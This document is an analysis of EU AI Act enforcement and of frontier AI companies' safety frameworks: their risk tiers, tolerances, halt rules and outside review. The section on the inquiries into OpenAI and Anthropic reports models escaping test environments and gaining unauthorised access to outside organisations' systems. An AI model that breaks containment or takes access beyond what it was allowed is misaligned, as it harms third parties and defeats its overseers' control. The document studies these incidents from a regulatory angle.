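The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Companies are legally obliged to answer formal requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

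None of the safety topics Virkkunen listed is about how a company decides that a risk is acceptable. The answers could still reveal a weak criterion indirectly. For example, if the hospital company's monitoring showed that criminals were getting past its safeguards more often than it had assumed, the AI Office could ask whether €50 million was still a realistic estimate. But the Commission began with parts of the Code where compliance is easier to check.

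### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Accidents during model testing are the first real test of the rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy organisation, told Soares that such incidents showed that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

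*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission's questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

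In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

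The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that it did. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

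The outcome matters for acceptance decisions too, because the halt rule in Measure 4.2 also applies to development and internal use. If the Act does not cover internal research, the AI Office may not be able to enforce that rule before a model goes on the market. Papadatos similarly wrote in 2025 that models used only inside a company for AI research fall outside the rules, although they are an important source of loss-of-control risk.

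OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, among the reasons to update a Model Report. The AI Office could therefore also ask each company whether the breaches undermined its case that the risk from its models already on the market was acceptable. If a company had assumed, for instance, that its test environments would contain its models, it would have to revise its estimate or explain why the incident did not change it.

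### Who does the checking

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff just before they took effect. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because the AI Office competes for specialists with the companies it supervises. They noted that AISI had recruited experts from leading developers in this way, although it has no regulation to enforce.

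The AI Office's workload depends on how many companies the rules cover. The drafters assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. Soder and Prović reported in July 2025 that about 33 models were already above the compute threshold, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. Fifteen providers that each updated one Model Report every six months would send the AI Office 30 reports a year. Its staff might have to examine a risk model for each of four or more risks, question the experts' estimates and repeat some of the tests to check each report properly.

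The AI Office has since gained other sources of information. Mätzler reports that it has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowing and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. The AI Office might not discover from the changelog that managers had raised a tier to fit a test result, but an employee who knew could report it through the whistleblower tool.

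The AI Office is also working on who may test models from outside. It has published a European Commission workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and has organised another workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena mentions a more ambitious proposal from Hungary to place EU safety teams inside the companies. Better access would help the AI Office check test scores and safeguards, but inspectors inside the hospital company would still need a standard for judging its €50 million figure.

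### Thresholds from the Commission's contractors

The Commission has hired outside experts who could help to develop such a standard. The contracts, worth about €9 million in total, come from a tender with six lots. Five cover risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". The sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents. In the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors for each risk have broadly the same tasks:

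- hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds";
- develop new tests that only the Commission can see, and adapt existing public ones;
- write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies;
- brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

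The non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN risks with SecureBio and SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling, and two other firms contribute expertise on weapons and on building tests. The project began in early 2026 and will last three years. The consortium includes organisations from both sides of the debate over whether a stated risk tolerance should bind developers. SaferAI's researchers want it to, while Koessler and colleagues at GovAI wanted it only to inform decisions.

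"Thresholds" here could mean the scores at which an AI model first gives criminals substantial help, or the scores at which the resulting harm becomes unacceptable. The tender says the thresholds should inform further work on evaluations, which fits the first meaning better. Contractors can find the first kind of score by research, but the second kind depends on someone deciding how much harm is too much.

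In the hospital example, contractors could work out how much added damage corresponds to each test score. That would not show which score is the limit, but it would let the AI Office convert every company's tier into the same unit. The AI Office could then see that a company with a tier at 90% accepts €20 million more damage than one with a tier at 75%, even if neither company had given a figure in euros.

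This would work only if the companies' tests were comparable with the contractors'. Developers cannot train their models to pass tests that only the Commission can see, but the hospital company could not define its tier as a score of 75% on a test it had never seen. The AI Office would have to run the secret test on each model itself, or work out how scores on it relate to scores on public tests.

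The thresholds could also become unofficial limits. If the AI Office questioned every company whose model scored above 75%, companies would soon treat 75% as the limit. The Code would then have something close to the tolerance it lacks, but contractors and officials would have chosen it out of public view rather than through the democratic process that Campos and colleagues recommended. The tender notice does not mention publishing the thresholds or making companies use them.

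CBRN weapons are also a difficult place to start because there is little evidence on biological risk. The consortium may therefore produce capability thresholds, such as a certain increase in a novice's success rate, before it can estimate the probability of harm associated with them. The contractors for cyber offence have more data.

### Guidance on the Code

The AI Office could ask for better justifications without waiting for these thresholds. Under the recitals, signatories agree to interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. Guidance could therefore make the vague terms in Measure 4.1 more precise.

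The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, sets priorities for companies, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The Commission does not appear to have published a similar report on Commitment 3, which covers risk analysis, or Commitment 4, which covers risk acceptance.

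The same method would suit Measure 4.1. A report could examine what a company must show to justify how its tiers "ensure" that a risk is acceptable, and compare this with the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power. Its checklist might include whether the company has stated how much harm it expects at each tier, over what period, and with which safeguards. The hospital company could provide all of this information, unlike a company that had copied its 75% from a competitor.

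A common limit would be harder to introduce through guidance, because under Measure 4.1 signatories choose how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission would more naturally put it in a revised Code. GovAI also notes that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revision. If the Commission reviewed the Code every two years, as the chairs suggested, the first review would fall in mid-2027, about a year and a half before the CBRN contractors are due to finish.

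## What signatories said and what their frameworks specify

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a statement when they decided to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. None said how much risk it would accept, and none objected to writing acceptance criteria. Several signatories have since published new safety policies, partly to meet the Code. These describe dangerous capabilities in some detail but rarely quantify them.

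### Statements on signing and refusing

Anthropic said the most about risk assessment. It wrote that the Code's mandatory Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing systemic risks. Measure 3.3 requires methods that go beyond best practice, and a company cannot easily show that its methods do so while best practice is still being developed.

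Anthropic also asked for flexibility, citing a recent change to its policy that clarified which attackers its security had to withstand. The policy's changelog shows that this change narrowed the protection, so flexibility can loosen a safeguard as well as improve it. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

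*The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, by OpenAI, is mostly about investment. In it, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the Code, asked for simple rules for start-ups, and announced plans for data centres and education. On risk, it cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that dates from 2023, and the system cards in which it publishes test results for major models. It did not discuss risk tiers or how it decides that a risk is acceptable. In a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI said it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

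In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two concerns could apply to Model Reports, but Google did not mention risk assessment or acceptance.

xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Telecomlive's *Musk's xAI to sign EU's AI code of practice*.

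By 22 July 2025, Mistral had committed to signing, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reported that Microsoft was likely to sign and that Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainties. Meta's objection was general and did not single out the risk criteria. The European Commission lists Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon as signatories.

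### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI described how its work fits the EU's requirements in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It listed its pre-release testing, system cards, outside testers and published rules for how models should behave. It said its internal frameworks help turn principles into decisions about risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting, security and incident response.

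The account says that OpenAI lets selected defenders use its most advanced cyber models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and works with EU and national agencies to make European systems more resilient. Restricting access this way is the kind of safeguard METR's template would require at a high cyber tier. OpenAI did not say which tier its models had reached, how much risk remained once it had restricted access, or why that amount was acceptable.

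The account refers readers to a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its risk criteria. It does not go through the Code measure by measure.

### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a public summary of the Framework that the company must give the AI Office. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. xAI (2026) issued a new framework a month later and took its four main risks from the Code.

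Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. For SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers. When it announced the framework, the company listed cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control among the risks covered, but not harmful manipulation. If the voluntary policy falls short of the Code, Anthropic is not necessarily in breach, because it may meet the requirement through the Frontier Compliance Framework.

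The table compares OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks with Anthropic's voluntary policy:

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are scenarios described? | Only as short examples for each tier | Yes, as four broad threats | Only in general terms |
| Is risk estimated? | Probability and severity for three of the four specified risks | Remaining risk for each threat, in separate reports | Probability and severity for each risk, but no results given |
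| Are tiers measurable in advance? | Tiers in words, with unpublished test levels | Numbers for one threshold only | Tiers mentioned but not defined |
| Is a risk tolerance stated? | No | No | No |
| Is there a halt rule? | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | No development, sale or use unless the risks are acceptable |

The AI Office can see more than this table shows, because signatories must give it unredacted Frameworks. A company may therefore have defined a tier precisely without publishing the definition.

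### Thresholds in words

OpenAI defines three tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. A model reaches the second cyber tier if, among other things, it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The hospital company would struggle to apply this wording because its model raises the number of successful attacks from six to nine a year, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether that is "substantial". METR's template is easier to apply because it specifies a success rate on challenges of a certain length.

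OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable. It says that it sets levels of test performance in advance, and that a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. It does not publish these levels, and it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so outsiders cannot predict which test result would move a model into the next tier.

The second CBRN tier has a more definite baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The tier covers models that, compared with this baseline, give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. Because the baseline is fixed, OpenAI cannot dismiss a new model's help because last year's model offered almost as much. Raman and colleagues had warned against comparing new models with recent ones in this way.

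OpenAI has no tier for harmful manipulation and does not say it estimates the risk. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since a short test cannot show how a campaign would affect millions of voters. But the Code requires an estimate and a capability tier for harmful manipulation. Unless the confidential Framework contains more, OpenAI does not meet Measures 3.4 and 4.1 for this risk.

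Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its main thresholds, and in April 2026 it added a second kind, "Tracked Capability Levels", in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to the contents list of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the process includes assessing "inherent" risk, which usually means the risk before safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

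In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says it expects to revise the document significantly and has outlined processes that can incorporate better tests as they mature. This flexibility suits an immature science, but without a fixed test result, outsiders cannot tell from the process when Microsoft would consider a model too dangerous.

Meta, which did not sign the Code, ties its thresholds more explicitly to scenarios. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases them on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. The scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill attackers, which avoids averaging professionals and novices together. The Code does not require signatories to define tiers by scenario. However, Meta's wording is no easier to measure than OpenAI's, because Meta puts no number on "substantially".

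### Thresholds in numbers

xAI's previous framework contained two numerical limits, which the company called its "risk acceptance criteria". According to xAI (2025), it would deploy a system only if:

- the model answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the non-profit SecureBio;
- the model was dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

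These limits are easy to check but are a poor measure of harm. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tries 14 wordings has about a 51% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may block every version of the same question, but the risk still depends partly on how many wordings a user tries. xAI did not explain how it derived the one-in-20 limit from an acceptable level of harm.

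The first limit measures how well the safeguards work (a key control indicator, in SaferAI's terms), and the second measures a tendency of the model. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities, which neither limit measures. xAI listed suitable tests, including Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, but set no limit on the scores.

The limit on dishonesty is also very lenient, since a model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether MASK is a sensible test for loss of control. It also objects to how xAI applied the limit to an earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI said the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because people would use it mainly for coding, but the limit had no exception for coding models.

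xAI had planned to add limits for other benchmarks. Instead, the risk sections of its June 2026 framework contain no numerical limits. They follow the Code's structure much more closely than the earlier version did, from risk scenarios to the decision to proceed, and cover all four specified risks. However, xAI refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without defining any tiers. That sentence and the one before it are identical to two sentences in OpenAI's framework, where the tiers do appear.

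The missing tiers matter most for cyber offence. In December 2025, xAI reported that its models were still less capable than a human professional at carrying out attacks, so it relied on training them to refuse. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already provide "meaningful uplift" in planning attacks and developing exploits. Readers cannot tell whether this change moved xAI's own models into a higher tier. xAI also promises a full risk assessment only once a year, whereas the Code generally requires one every six months for a signatory's most capable models.

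Anthropic gives its most precise numbers in its threshold for the automation of AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

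In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years at that rate would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so an 81-fold improvement in one year would be double the usual speed.

Even with these numbers, the threshold is hard to apply. If AI systems doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed in such a case, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like.

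Anthropic's other thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of these kinds, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic defines them qualitatively and says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Its voluntary policy has no separate threshold for cyber offence or harmful manipulation.

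### Estimates without a tolerance

OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". If the tier serves as the estimate, OpenAI cannot use the estimate to check whether the tier is in the right place. The hospital company calculated the damage separately from the test score, so it could notice that a tier at 90% was too high.

OpenAI comes closest to a tolerance in its definition of systemic risk, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The figures resemble those in California's law. OpenAI's definition gives a severity but not the probability it would accept, so it is not a tolerance in SaferAI's sense. A limit on single incidents could also miss frequent smaller ones. A hundred ransomware attacks that cost €10 million each would cause €1 billion in damage, though each attack would be far below the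 limit.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the risk that remains after safeguards. It describes the reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but its policy does not require a probability. Anthropic then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Suppose the hospital company's model adds €60 million of ransomware damage but saves hospitals €200 million through better scheduling. A company that weighs benefits could release the model, whereas one with a fixed €50 million tolerance could not. The Code's Measures on acceptance do not mention benefits.

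Companies also have a legal reason to avoid precise limits. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a precise limit than that it accepted more risk than was "appropriate". For example, a company that promises to stop at a score of 75% has clearly broken its promise if it releases a model that scores 78%.

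### Safety margins in practice

OpenAI's main safety margin is that it may treat a model as having reached a new threshold if it cannot rule this out, as it has done in the past. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools may later bring out more. This addresses under-elicitation without a fixed margin in percentage points, but OpenAI does not say how much doubt is enough for it to treat a threshold as reached.

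The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the next capability threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced this with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It said that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish one.

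This experience supports the drafters' decision not to set a fixed margin in the Code, but it does not justify leaving the margin undefined, because a company can still state how it allows for uncertainty in each test.

### When the companies would stop

xAI's halt rule is the broadest. It follows Measure 4.2 almost word for word and covers development, sale and use. With no published tiers, however, outsiders have no way to tell when the rule should apply.

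OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company "may" approve further development and internal use. It does not expressly say it would stop developing a model with unacceptable risk, as Measure 4.2 requires. Its framework applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

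Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay only for models that reach the threshold for automated research, and only in two situations:

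- Anthropic has a significant lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument because one company's pause does little to protect the public if criminals can use another company's model.

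Companies can also use the same argument to excuse almost any release. Suppose a rival's model already adds €120 million of damage a year, and the hospital company's new model would add €60 million on its own. Criminals would keep using the rival's model, so the hospital company could say its release changes nothing. The rival could say the same about its next model. Koessler and colleagues identified this problem with measuring risk against what competitors do.

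Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. The Code has no equivalent exception, and as a signatory Anthropic must follow Measure 4.2 whatever its voluntary policy allows.

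### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) looks for evidence that companies were already doing what the Code's third draft would require. For individual safety measures in that draft, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. A passage can show that a measure has a precedent in industry, but not that the company's practice would satisfy it. The final Code also differs from the third draft on some of the points that matter most for risk acceptance, such as the "unacceptable" tier.

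SaferAI's study of December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, goes further and gives scores. Its researchers assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

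| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company in the study could triple its overall score by copying its competitors, but copying would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance and thresholds. No company had a well-defined risk tolerance that others could adopt. All scored below 25% on defining one, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

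The researchers also found that most companies kept discretion over important decisions. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left it unclear whether a company would pause. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

These scores reflect what companies had published, not what they did, and the presence of commitments more than their quality. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They based the criteria on SaferAI's own proposal, which three of them (Campos, Papadatos and Murray) had helped to write. A company could therefore score badly for lacking a risk tolerance that the Code does not require. The study also includes companies that have not signed the Code, such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

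The results are out of date for some companies. Anthropic received its 34% score before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI and xAI published their current frameworks after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with individual Measures of the Code, also uses 2025 versions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that signing the Code is a poor guide to a company's safety practices. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it tests more broadly and works with a range of outside testers. Two other signatories, xAI and Mistral, received failing grades, and Mistral came last. Meta, which refused to sign, rose to fourth place. The index covers much more than risk criteria, so these grades do not show whether a company complies with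 Measure 4.1.

### Outside review of a company's argument

A well-written framework does not guarantee a convincing argument for releasing a particular model. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to judge the arguments in its Risk Reports. They see a report with almost no redactions, assess whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and say where they disagree. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

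The reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers, since they might hesitate to criticise it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

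In the hospital company's case, such a reviewer could question why the experts put the chance of a takeover at 0.30 rather than 0.40, and say publicly whether the €50 million limit still holds. Under the Code, the public might see only a summary that calls the risk "moderate".

Anthropic must obtain a full review of a report only if it covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment. The reviewers have no veto, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can decide whether the assessment is adequate before the reviewers finish.
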